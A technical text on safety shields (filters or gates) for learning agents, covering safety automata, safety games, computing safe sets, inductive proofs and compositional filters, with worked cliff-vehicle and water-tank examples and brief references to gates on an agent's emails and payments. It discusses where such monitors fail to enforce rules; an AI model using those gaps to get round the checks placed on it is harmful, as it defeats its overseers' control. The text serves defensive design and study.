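Letting the gate replace actions as well as block them can make the agent more useful, but it doesn't allow the gate to enforce any additional policies. Letting the gate make random decisions doesn't either.

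The theorem assumes that the gate receives the correct truth value of every proposition. That is reasonable for "the recipient is on the approved list", but "the email contains personal data" may need a judge that can make mistakes, a case Ray analyses separately. Even a simple proposition can leave out cases. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the proposition "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

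The theorem also assumes that blocking an action is harmless. That is usually true of blocking an email, but a vehicle can keep rolling after the filter blocks a command. For physical systems, the theorem can therefore only identify requirements that a filter can't enforce.

### Turn the formula into an automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues note that known algorithms can check whether an LTL formula is a safety property and translate it into a safety automaton. A quick test is often enough for the check. Once ¬ has been moved inward so that it applies only to atomic propositions, the formula is a safety property if its only other operators are ∧, ∨, X, G and W. Formulas that fail this test may still be safety properties. For example, (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ fails because it contains U, but it is the definition of φ W ψ.

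A safety automaton reads a trace one step at a time and moves between finitely many states, some of which are safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) defines it so that once it leaves the safe states, it can never return to them, just as no continuation can repair a bad prefix.

The tank's rule for a valve that has just closed is a good example:

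G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

To build the automaton, ask after each step what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Each distinct answer becomes a state.

1. At the start, the rest of the trace only has to satisfy the rule itself. Call this state **free**. If the valve is closed at the next step, nothing changes, since the rule applies only after an open step.
2. If the valve is open, a switch may follow. The rest of the trace must satisfy the rule and also the condition close → (X close ∧ XX close). Call this state **opened**. Another open step leads back to the same state.
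3. If the valve closes from "opened", it has been closed for one step and must stay closed for two more. Call this state **two left**.
4. A further closed step leads to **one left**, and another leads back to "free".
5. If the valve opens in "two left" or "one left", the automaton moves to **violated** and stays there.

| State | Next state if the valve is open | Next state if the valve is closed |
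|---|---|---|
| free | opened | free |
| opened | opened | two left |
| two left | violated | one left |
| one left | violated | free |
| violated | violated | violated |

The trace open, open, close, close, open passes through "opened", "opened", "two left" and "one left" before reaching "violated". With one more closed step before the last opening, the automaton would return to "free" and accept the trace.

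The rule holds exactly when the automaton is never in "violated", so the automaton turns the formula into an invariant. A filter that enforces only this rule stores the current state and refuses "open" when that state is "two left" or "one left". Adding the corresponding rule for opening gives an automaton with eight states. At ten steps a second, the closing rule alone would need 32 states.

The automaton has no information about how much water is in the tank, so the engineer has to combine it with the model to predict an overflow. Doing this is part of computing the filter.

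### Replace "eventually" with a deadline

A deadline turns many liveness properties into safety properties. For example, the payment rule can require a confirmation within three steps:

G(pay → (X confirm ∨ XX confirm ∨ XXX confirm))

This rule has bad prefixes, namely those in which a payment is followed by three steps without a confirmation. If "confirm" is an action of the agent, Ray's gate can enforce the rule. After "pay", "browse", "browse", the gate blocks every action except "confirm".

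However, enforcing the deadline does not guarantee a confirmation. The agent may keep proposing other actions, which the gate keeps blocking. Blocked actions have no effect, so the third step after the payment never occurs, and the payment can remain unconfirmed forever without breaking the rule.

The requirement therefore includes how to treat a run that stops early. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a rule requiring a program to release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. They count a run that ends after eight steps without a release as a violation, even though the deadline had not passed. Under this interpretation, the rule is no longer purely a safety property.

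A deadline in seconds is harder to enforce than one in steps. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait longer than some maximum for a resource. If the maximum is a number of execution steps, a monitor can halt the program before the limit, and no further steps occur. If it is a number of seconds, halting the program doesn't help, because time keeps passing. The rule is still a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it. To meet a real-time deadline, the filter needs an action of its own that is certain to succeed in time, such as full braking.

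Keeping that action available can restrict the agent long before the deadline applies. At speed 3, the vehicle can just meet a three-step deadline for stopping after a signal. If the engineer shortens the deadline to two steps and the signal can arrive at any time, the filter must keep the vehicle at speed 2 or below throughout the journey.

A deadline also rejects some behaviour that the original requirement allowed, such as a confirmation that arrives at the fourth step.

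### Which checks a program can carry out

A policy that can never block anything may be vacuous, so this is worth checking before deployment. For a finite automaton, a program can check by searching for a path from the initial state to "violated". Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that one can also tell from an automaton's structure whether it specifies a safety or a liveness property.

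Counters can make such checks impossible. Ray proves that if policies can use two counters that go up, go down and can be compared with zero, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it ever rules anything out. The proof uses two-counter machines, simple programs that can carry out any computation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine eventually halts.

For any such machine, Ray constructs a policy in which each "tick" action executes one instruction and reaching the halt instruction is a violation. Another action, "safe", leads to a state from which no violation is possible, so some traces satisfy the policy whether or not the machine halts. Some trace violates the policy exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could determine whether any trace violates such a policy could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

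A gate can still enforce these policies, since it only has to execute one instruction at a time. But no general tool can determine in advance whether the gate will ever block anything, though particular policies may be easy to analyse.

The problem is decidable under restrictions that still allow many practical rules. In Ray's decidable class, counters never decrease, and each guard compares one counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant. Counters for individual recipients must also be independent. The class includes "authenticate before access", spending caps for each recipient, and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

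Two simplifications make the check possible. First, the total spent never falls, so with a cap of 500 euros the check can treat all totals above 500 as one value. Whole-euro totals then need only 502 values, one for each total from 0 to 500 and one for everything above. Second, if a sequence of payments exceeds the cap for one recipient, the payments to that recipient alone also exceed it, so a program has to examine only one recipient, however many there are. The check is in PSPACE, so its memory use grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy, though its running time may grow exponentially.

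The ban on comparing counters with each other is essential. Without it, one counter could record increases and another decreases, and their difference would behave like a single counter that goes both up and down. Testing whether the two counters are equal would then test whether that single counter is zero.

A daily spending limit can use a new counter for each combination of recipient and date instead of resetting a counter at midnight, provided a trusted clock supplies the date. If a rule needs counters that decrease, such as a budget in which refunds reduce the total spent, the engineer can give each counter a maximum value. The automaton is then finite, so a program can search it for violations, although it may have many states.

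## Build a model and compute the filter

To compute the filter, the engineer combines the automaton with a model of the environment. A program then searches the combined model for states from which no choice of actions can prevent a violation of the safety requirement.

### What the model must contain

A finite model lists the states, the states in which a run can start, the actions available in each state, and every state that can follow each action. It also needs the labelling, so that the automaton can read its traces. It does not need probabilities, because the filter must handle every state an action can lead to, however unlikely.

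The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect whether the requirement is met. In the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, the heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance. The agent has to learn this relationship to save energy, but the model needs only the level and the valve.

The model must allow every move the real environment can make, because the filter may fail against a move the model omits. Extra moves do not endanger safety, though they can make the filter block more actions than necessary.

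To state this condition, Alshiekh and colleagues write the model as an automaton that reads labels and actions. For every trace s₀a₀s₁a₁… that the real system can produce, the automaton must stay in its allowed states while it reads (f(s₀), a₀)(f(s₁), a₁)…, where f is the labelling function. A small model can meet this condition even if the real system has infinitely many states.

Rounding is one reason an action needs several next states. Suppose the model records distances in whole metres, rounded down, and the real vehicle covers between 2 and 2.5 metres in a step. If the recorded distance is 6 metres, the true distance after the step is between 3.5 and 5 metres, so the model must list both 3 and 4 as next states.

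In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) built such a model for a wheeled robot by dividing its positions and headings into cells. Building the model and computing the filters took about three minutes with position cells 0.10 units wide, and 19 minutes with cells 0.06 units wide. A coarse grid saves time but blocks more actions, and can make it look as if no filter exists when one does.

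### The safety game

The computation treats the combined automaton and model as a game. One player chooses the actions, and the other chooses what the environment does, within the limits of the model. A position is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the automaton and m is a state of the model. The first player loses if the automaton ever reaches "violated". The real environment may not be hostile, but a strategy that wins against a hostile environment also works against any other that stays within the model.

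To find the positions from which the first player can win, the program starts with every position that does not yet violate the requirement and removes the hopeless ones in rounds:

```
W₀    =  all positions that do not yet violate the requirement
Wᵢ₊₁  =  the positions in Wᵢ from which at least one action
         leads only to positions in Wᵢ
```

A position survives a round if a single action works against every move of the environment. Having a different action for each move is enough only if the player choosing the action sees the environment's move first. The model therefore has to specify who moves first. In the tank game, the filter sees the new water level before the agent sets the valve.

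The rounds stop when one removes nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many positions and every earlier round removes at least one. The remaining positions form the safe set, known in game theory as the winning region. The filter permits an action exactly when every possible next position is in this set. A separate argument shows that the agent can then never leave it.

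### The cliff example

For the vehicle, let d be the number of free cells between it and the edge, and v its speed, from 0 to 3. An action raises the speed by one, keeps it, or lowers it by one, within these limits. The vehicle then moves v cells at its new speed. It crashes if d falls below 0. (The earlier examples measured the distance in metres and counted zero as a crash, so each d here is one less than the distance there.) The requirement is an invariant, so the automaton adds nothing to the model and a position is just a pair (d, v).

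The first round removes three states. At (0,2), braking leaves a speed of 1, which takes the vehicle over the edge. At (0,3) and (1,3), braking leaves a speed of 2, which also takes it over the edge. The second round removes (2,3), because braking there leads to (0,2), which is not a crash but was removed in the first round, and the other actions take the vehicle over the edge immediately. The third round removes nothing.

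| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | removed in round 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 2 | safe |

The safe set is therefore d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The right-hand side is the braking distance, the (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 cells a vehicle covers when it brakes from speed v to a stop. The state (2,3) is the one that looked harmless in the first example, where the vehicle was three metres from the edge at full speed.

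To see how the filter uses this set, suppose the vehicle is at (3,2).

| Proposed action | New speed | Next state | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 3 | (0,3) | blocks it |
| hold speed | 2 | (1,2) | permits it |
| brake | 1 | (2,1) | permits it |

Accelerating would not cause a crash at this step, but it would put the vehicle on the last cell at speed 3, where it could not avoid going over the edge at the next step.

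So far, each action in a given state has had only one possible outcome. Suppose now that the road may be icy, so a moving vehicle can slide one extra cell at any step. The same computation then gives a smaller safe set, which requires d ≥ 2 at speed 2 and d ≥ 5 at speed 3. At (3,2), holding speed leads to (1,2) or (0,2). Neither is in the new safe set, so the filter permits only braking. This restriction also applies on dry days, because the model doesn't distinguish dry roads from icy ones.

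For a given model, every safety property has a single most permissive filter. Suppose two filters both keep the requirement true, and a third permits whatever either of them permits. Each action the third permits leads to a state from which one of the first two can keep the requirement true, so the third is also safe. Combining all safe filters this way gives the most permissive one. Combining filters this way can fail for requirements with "eventually". If one filter sends a robot to its charger clockwise and another sends it anticlockwise, a filter that permits both lets the robot go back and forth forever without ever reaching the charger.

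### The water tank's thresholds

In the model, inflow and outflow make the level rise by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and fall by 0 to 1 litre per second while it is closed. These rates, the labelling's limits of 1 and 99 litres, and the three-second rule determine when the filter lets the agent switch the valve.

- **Opening:** the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. The level must not exceed 99 litres, so the filter permits opening only at 93 litres or less.
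- **Closing:** the valve must then stay closed for three seconds, which can cost 3 litres. The level must not fall below 1 litre, so the filter permits closing only at 4 litres or more.

The filter also has to force some switches. A closed valve must open once the level is below 2 litres, since another second could take it below 1 litre. The valve then has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. Similarly, an open valve must close once the level is above 97 litres.

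At 3 litres with the valve open, closing it might be safe if nobody uses hot water for the next few seconds. The filter still blocks it, because in the model a litre can flow out every second. The coarse labels also make the filter slightly more restrictive. If it could enforce the original limits of 0 and 100 litres exactly, it could permit opening the valve at any level below 94 litres and closing it at any level above 3.

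Alshiekh and colleagues computed this filter from a game with 602 states. Two of these are bookkeeping states, one for all violations and one for all departures from the model. Most of the states are in the safe set.

### List the safe actions or correct the chosen one

Both kinds of filter come from the same safe set. One gives the agent a list of permitted actions. The other corrects the agent's choice, so it must also choose a replacement action.

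Pranger and Könighofer leave this choice to the user of their library. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, if that is always safe, or the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues pick the safe action numerically closest to the proposed one. They note that this does not guarantee good long-run performance, and that choosing the best replacement is an open problem. This problem does not arise with the list, because the agent chooses the action.

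Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent ranks several actions and the filter takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the filter picks an action itself.

Replacing actions also complicates learning, since the reward comes from an action the agent did not choose. The training program can penalise the rejected action or give it the replacement's reward. With the second option, the agent may learn to prefer an unsafe action because the filter always replaces it with a good one. Neither option guarantees safety, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the filter in place after training.

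An experiment with a two-player version of the computer game Snake supports this advice. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents with and without a filter and compared what they learned. In most cases, the agents trained with a filter chose more unsafe actions, even when they received a penalty for each action the filter blocked. Removing a filter because the agent seems to have learned to be safe may therefore leave a more dangerous agent than one trained without a filter.

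The agent may also need to see the filter's state. At 50 litres, the tank's filter permits closing the valve if it opened three seconds ago, but not if it opened one second ago. An agent that observes only the water level cannot tell these cases apart. If the agent observes both the environment and the filter, the standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges to the best policy still apply.

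### The first experiments with learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their filters on four kinds of task, in one of the first demonstrations of the method with learning agents.

| Task | Requirement | Time to compute | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Hit no wall or opponent, and stay on a bomb for at most two steps in a row | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
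| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Hit no wall or moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Simulated car driving around a block | Hit no wall | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without divers on board | not reported | No violations, same learning speed |
| Hot-water tank | Never overflow or run dry, and keep each valve setting for three seconds | under 1 s | Best policy reached much sooner |

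Without a filter, the simulated car was still crashing at the end of training. The unfiltered robots also incurred penalties for violations. A larger penalty did not solve the problem, because the agent trained with it on the smaller grid never reached the best score.

In the grid worlds, the agent learns faster because each time the filter rejects an action, the agent can update its estimates for both the rejected action and the replacement. If it submitted a ranking of three actions, it can update up to four. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected ones found the shortest route. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties settled on a worse route.

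The safety results are what the theory predicts, so they mainly show that the construction works in practice. The learning results are more informative but come from small tasks with favourable conditions. The grid-world models were exact, and the Seaquest filter read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent had to work from the screen. Estimating these values from images would have been much harder for the filter.

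### When the model becomes too large

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A model of one vehicle with 100 possible distances and four speeds has 400 states, and a model of three such vehicles has 64 million.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, ran into this limit with a column of cars that must each stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without touching it. For three cars, they stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. They could finish it after reducing the maximum distance to 50 metres, but it still took 78 minutes.

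They then computed a separate filter for each car, which needs only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. At first no such filter existed. A car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and in the model a collision leaves both cars stopped and uncontrolled, after which the car in front may back into them.

The solution is to let each filter assume that the car behind will keep its distance. The rearmost car has nothing behind it, so its filter needs no assumption. Its guarantee justifies the assumption made by the filter of the next car ahead, and so on up the line. The order matters because if two filters relied on each other, neither guarantee would have an independent basis.

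With this method, computing the filter for the 50-metre version took 3 seconds instead of 78 minutes. For the full 200 metres, computing one filter took 6.5 seconds, and the same filter worked for every controlled car in a column of ten. The cars do not need to communicate while driving. However, the separate filters may block joint manoeuvres that a central filter would permit. Someone also has to find suitable guarantees for the individual agents, and Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art".

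Another option is to analyse only the near future while the system runs. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues give the example of a service robot in a corridor, which has no decision to make until it reaches the end. While the robot is still in the corridor, the filter can analyse the choices available at the end and their consequences over the next k steps. It never has to store results for places the robot does not visit.

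The cliff example shows how large k has to be. After i rounds, the set Wᵢ contains exactly the states from which the vehicle can avoid a crash for i more steps. From (5,3), holding speed leads to (2,3), and the vehicle then crashes two steps later at the latest. A filter that looks two steps ahead permits the action, while one that looks three steps ahead blocks it. Three steps are enough everywhere in this model because the set stops changing after the second round. With a top speed of 30 cells per step and the same brakes, the filter would have to look 30 steps ahead.

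In a model without known braking distances, a suitable k is harder to find, and if k is too small, the agent can reach a state in which every action is dangerous. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues also give no upper limit on the computing time, so the robot may have to wait at the end of the corridor, whereas a car on a motorway cannot wait.

### When the requirement changes during a run

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one changes the set of forbidden states. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues divide the area the robot can see into 20 × 20 cells and prepare one filter for each cell that could contain an obstacle. This requires 400 computations, whereas preparing a filter for every possible arrangement of obstacles would require 2⁴⁰⁰.

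When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps the actions that all the corresponding filters permit. This can leave the robot with no permitted action, because one filter may permit only a left turn where another permits only a right turn. The program therefore runs the rounds again to remove these dead ends and the states that lead to them. It considers only the actions kept in the first step, which made it up to five times faster than starting from scratch.

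A new obstacle can also appear too late for the new filter to have a safe action available. To prevent this, each filter treats everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so the robot can always stay within the area that was visible when that filter took effect. If the next filter does not cover the robot's current state, the old one stays in use until a later filter does. This works as long as the obstacles do not move.

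The filtered robot had no collisions, but it sometimes got stuck. The updates took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, but a step in the robot's model lasts only 0.1 seconds, so the method would need to be considerably faster to control a robot at that pace.

Running time is also a problem for filters that solve a mathematical problem at every step instead of looking up the answer in a table. Corsi and colleagues, whose navigation filter slowed the agent by a factor of more than 30, reduced the slowdown by first using a verifier to identify regions of the input in which the neural network is certain to act safely. The filter runs only in the other regions. The proof then depends on the network, so the verification has to be repeated whenever the agent is retrained.

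### When no filter exists

If the start state is not in the safe set, as when the vehicle starts at (2,3), no filter can enforce the requirement in that model. In that case, the engineer can require a lower starting speed or fit stronger brakes. If the ice could push even a stationary vehicle one cell forward at every step, the rounds would remove every state, and no choice of start state would help.

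In larger models the cause is often hard to see. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short sequence of moves with which the environment can force a violation. In one of their examples, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent then chooses a whole number y:

G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x))

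The environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2. The first choice requires y to be above 1 at the next step, and the second requires it to be below 2, but no whole number satisfies both. A solver finds this sequence by checking whether there are values of x that break the rule for all values of y, first for one step, then for two, and so on until it succeeds, which here happens at two steps.

Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the agent, which makes the search much harder. On a set of industrial examples, searches for fixed sequences of 100 steps took less than 20 seconds after some preparation. Half of the searches for reactive strategies of 20 steps did not finish, and the rest took between eight minutes and almost two hours with the faster method.

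Such a sequence can show the engineer what to change. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues describe two cases for a drone that must avoid obstacles in the wind. In one, the wind is so strong that the drone hits an obstacle whatever it does. If wind this strong really occurs, the drone needs stronger motors or has to stay on the ground. In the other, the wind reverses direction from one step to the next. Real wind does not do this, so the engineer can remove such reversals from the model.

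Removing a possibility from the model adds an assumption that the environment never produces it, and the proof holds only if that assumption is true. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, but it must be off when methane is present because running it could cause an explosion. No filter can follow both rules if the water is high while methane is present, so the model assumes that this never happens.

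If the system observes both at once, their program weakens the assumption to fit what happened and checks whether a filter still exists. It weakens the requirements only if no filter exists, and then it computes a new one. This order keeps as much of the original specification as possible. In the mine, however, one of the two rules has to be weakened, and it would be better for an engineer to decide in advance whether to risk a flood or an explosion.

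Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that engineers may also choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, rather than because they describe the environment. Their main example is an arbiter, a component that gives two devices access to a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, must never grant both at once, and must grant nothing while it is switched off. The original specification assumes that the arbiter is never switched off.

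When this assumption fails, an earlier repair method drops it, along with the rule that the arbiter grants nothing while switched off. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel propose two weaker assumptions that allow every rule to be kept. One is that the arbiter is switched on whenever it grants access. But this is logically equivalent to the rule that it grants nothing while switched off, so the new specification assumes what the controller was supposed to ensure.

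The other assumption is that the arbiter always gets switched on again eventually. This constrains the environment, but it has no bad prefixes, so no monitor could detect a violation. A deadline, such as "the arbiter is never off for more than ten steps in a row", is a stronger assumption, but the engineer can check it on the running system.

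## Prove that the filter preserves the invariant

If a separate proof shows that a safe set works, it doesn't matter whether an engineer guessed the set or a program with a bug computed it. The proof is usually much easier than finding the set, because it consists of conditions on single states and single steps, which induction extends to infinite traces.

### The four obligations

Let S be the proposed safe set. A filter keeps G ¬crash true if it meets four obligations:

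1. **Start:** every state in which a run can start is in S.
2. **Preservation:** from every state in S, each permitted action leads only to states in S.
3. **Availability:** in every state in S, the filter permits at least one action.
4. **Exclusion:** no state in S is a crash.

The state at step 0 is in S by the start obligation. Now suppose the state at step i is in S. By availability, the filter permits some action there, and only a permitted action takes effect. By preservation, the state at step i + 1 is then also in S, whatever the environment does. So every state of every trace is in S, and by exclusion none of these states is a crash. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it covers every agent.

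A set that meets the start and preservation obligations is an inductive invariant. Lamport's 1977 proof about the message buffer has the same form, but a proof about a filter must also show availability.

### Why "no crash yet" is too weak

The set of all states without a crash, which in the cliff model means d ≥ 0, is too large to serve as S because it includes states from which every action crashes. One example is (0,2), with no free cells left and a speed of 2. Braking leads to (−1,1), holding speed to (−2,2) and accelerating to (−3,3). Preservation fails if the filter permits any of these actions, and availability fails if it permits none.

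*CIll* (2026) uses the term "counterexample to induction" for a state that satisfies a condition but has a successor that violates it. A requirement can still hold when such a state exists. With the computed filter in place, the vehicle never reaches (0,2), so ¬crash holds at every step. The induction fails because ¬crash alone does not rule out (0,2).

The remedy is to strengthen the condition. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) defines an inductive strengthening of a property P as a formula F such that F ∧ P is inductive. For the cliff, d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 is such a strengthening. It excludes (0,2) and the three other states that the computation removed. In larger systems, the strengthening is often a list of lemmas. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) points out that each lemma must be an invariant, but only their conjunction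 with the safety property has to be inductive.

Another option is k-induction, which assumes that the condition held at the last k steps instead of only the last one. Suppose the vehicle brakes at every step. If it crashes, its speed at that step is at least 1, so three steps earlier it was at least 4, which is above the model's top speed. After three crash-free steps in a row, the next must therefore be crash-free too, and ¬crash needs no strengthening. With a top speed of 30, k would have to be 30. According to *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019), a suitable k-inductive invariant exists exactly when an ordinary one does, so k-induction can make a proof easier to find but cannot prove more systems safe.

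### The proof for the cliff filter

Take S to be the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. If an action changes the speed to v′, the vehicle moves to d − v′. The new state is in S if

d − v′ ≥ v′(v′ − 1)/2, which is the same as d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2.

The filter permits an action exactly when this inequality holds. A new speed of 1, 2 or 3 therefore requires at least 1, 3 or 6 free cells, respectively.

**Start.** The vehicle from the first example starts at (8,3), and 8 ≥ 3.

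**Preservation.** The filter's test is the condition for the next state to be in S, so no permitted action can leave S.

**Availability.** Braking always passes the test. If v ≥ 1, the new speed is v′ = v − 1, and

d − (v − 1) ≥ v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 = v′(v′ − 1)/2.

The first step uses the assumption that the current state is in S. If v = 0, braking leaves the state unchanged.

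**Exclusion.** For whole numbers v ≥ 0, v(v − 1)/2 is never negative, so d ≥ 0 throughout S.

The bound is tight, because full braking from (3,3) takes the vehicle through (1,2) and (0,1) to (0,0), where it stops on the last free cell.

The proof does not depend on the top speed of 3 or on a maximum distance, so it covers every version of the model, while the computation covers one version at a time. The proof does require speeds to be whole numbers. At a speed of 0.5, v(v − 1)/2 is −0.125, so S would contain positions slightly over the edge and exclusion would fail.

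Changing the model can also break the proof. On the icy road, where a moving vehicle can slide one extra cell, braking from (3,3) can lead to (0,2). Each braking step can cover up to v cells while the vehicle is still moving, so the condition for v ≥ 1 becomes d ≥ (v − 1)(v + 2)/2. With this condition, the same algebra works.

### What goes wrong when an obligation is missing

Each filter in the table meets three of the obligations and fails the one in the first column.

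| Missing obligation | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The cliff filter, with the vehicle starting at (2,3) | The crash is unavoidable from the beginning. |
| Preservation | The dry-road filter on an icy road | At (3,2) it permits holding speed, and a slide leads to (0,2). |
| Availability | A filter that permits any action that does not crash at once | At (0,2) it has no action left to permit. |
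| Exclusion | S contains all states, including crashes | The filter permits everything. |

A missing availability proof is the easiest to overlook, because a trace that ends at (0,2) contains no crash. But the real vehicle is still moving at speed 2, and the proof does not cover what the software does next.

A limit on risk can also leave the filter with no action to permit. If the filter permits only actions whose probability of a violation is below a fixed threshold, every action may exceed that threshold in some states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one available, so the safest action is always permitted. However, the filter then no longer guarantees a fixed limit on the risk of each action.

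### The theorems for computed filters

Alshiekh and colleagues prove correctness for every filter computed from a safety game, so nobody has to repeat the induction for each new model. They make three assumptions:

- The real environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The engineer does not need to know them.
- The model allows every sequence of labels and actions that this environment can produce.
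- A safety automaton expresses the requirement over the same labels and actions.

The start position must also be in the safe set. The theorem then guarantees that every trace the environment, filter and agent produce together satisfies the requirement, and that the filter permits at least one action at every step.

The proof follows the four obligations. From any position in the safe set, the filter permits at least one action after each possible observation, and every permitted action leads to a position in the set. Exclusion relies on the second assumption because the filter also wins the game if the environment departs from the model.

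In the tank's game, every departure from the model leads to a single state that counts as permanently won. Every action is winning in that state, so a filter built literally from the game permits everything after the first departure. The theorem still holds, but an engineer would probably want the filter to switch to a cautious fallback.

The second theorem is about minimal interference. If the filter blocks an action after some history, then there is an MDP, consistent with that history and the model, in which taking the action gives a positive probability of a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues construct this MDP by giving equal probability to every move the model allows. The filter blocked the action because the environment could then force a violation. A violation of a safety property takes finitely many steps, so a random environment makes the necessary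 moves with positive probability.

The real environment may be a different MDP from the one used to compute the filter. For example, a filter computed for icy roads interferes minimally in this sense even if the road is always dry.

A set can meet the four obligations without being the largest set that does. For a vehicle that starts at speed 0 or 1, the set with v ≤ 1 and d ≥ 0 meets all of them, and its filter never lets the vehicle go faster than 1. This filter is safe, but its interference is far from minimal.

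### Why correct filters can block each other

Suppose one filter correctly enforces only the tank's water limits and another correctly enforces only the three-second valve rule. At 96 litres, if the valve has been closed for a long time, both filters permit opening it, since one second adds at most 2 litres and the limit is 99. If the level then rises to 98, the first filter permits only closing the valve, because another second could bring the level to 100, while the second permits only leaving it open, so no action satisfies both. A filter for the whole formula avoids this because it does not permit opening the valve above 93 litres.

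If a combined filter permits only the actions that both filters permit, the state stays in both safe sets. Start, preservation and exclusion therefore carry over to the combined filter, but availability may not. For this reason, Brorholt and colleagues call two filters compatible only if they permit a common action in every state, and their composition theorem requires that the combined filter exist. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also intersects the lists of permitted actions, for agents that cannot observe their exact state.

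Supervisory control has the same problem. In *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020) describe supervisors that are each safe and as permissive as possible. Under each one, the system can still reach a designated goal state from every reachable state. Together, the supervisors may still prevent the system from reaching a goal state. The engineer can check for such conflicts and, if there are any, compute an additional coordinator. For models that follow certain rules, Goorden and colleagues draw a graph of how the requirements connect the components. If the graph has no cycles, the requirements cannot conflict and no coordinator is needed.

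Filters that replace actions can invalidate each other's decisions. Suppose an agent orders 100 units at 8 euros each, and a filter approves the 800-euro total because the limit is 900. A second filter then replaces the outdated price with the correct one, 12 euros, which raises the total to 1,200. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) proves that running every filter again on the corrected action restores safety if the corrections eventually stop and nothing else changes before the action takes effect.

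The sequence of corrections can matter too. If the first filter can also reduce quantities, correcting the price first gives an order of 75 units. Applying the limit first leaves the order at 100 units, and the later price correction takes it over the limit. In Besanson's test of two such corrections, the sequence changed the result in 86 of 243 cases.

### When each filter relies on the others

With several agents, one agent's action may be safe only if another agent cooperates. Brorholt and colleagues did not let their cars' filters rely on each other in a circle, because circular reasoning is generally unsound. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. Suppose also that we prove agent 1 chooses 0 if agent 2 does, and agent 2 chooses 0 if agent 1 does. Both statements are still true when both agents choose 1, because their "if" parts are false,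 so the proofs don't rule out the unsafe result.

The two-agent example comes from *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), which shows how to make circular reliance sound. Each agent's promise is a safety formula, and a single computation checks all the promises together. The computation keeps a joint state only if each agent can be given its own list of permitted actions such that every combination of actions from those lists leads to another kept state. The proof is then a single ordinary induction over the joint states, and it does not assume that any agent keeps its promise.

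The promises must together imply the overall requirement, the computation must not remove the start state, and each agent must be able to work out its own list from what it observes. In one test, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third goes through. Without promises, the third agent's filter has to keep it away from the doors, because the others might leave. If the others promise to stay until it reaches its goal, it can go through. However, the computation covers all the agents jointly, so it loses much of the speed that Brorholt and colleagues gained by computing each filter separately.

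### Tools for checking the obligations

Several kinds of tool can check the obligations, and they differ in what the engineer still has to trust.

| Method | How it checks the braking step | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Algebra for all speeds and distances | The people who check the algebra |
| Model checker | Tries every state of a finite model | The checker |
| SMT solver | Searches for numbers that break the inequality | The solver and the translation into its input language |
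| KeYmaera X | Derives it from a fixed set of axioms | A small core and the procedures for real arithmetic |
| Lean | Checks a formal proof | The kernel, the compiler and the software that runs them |

In every case, the engineer also has to trust that the theorem describes the right model and that the deployed filter follows the rule in the theorem.

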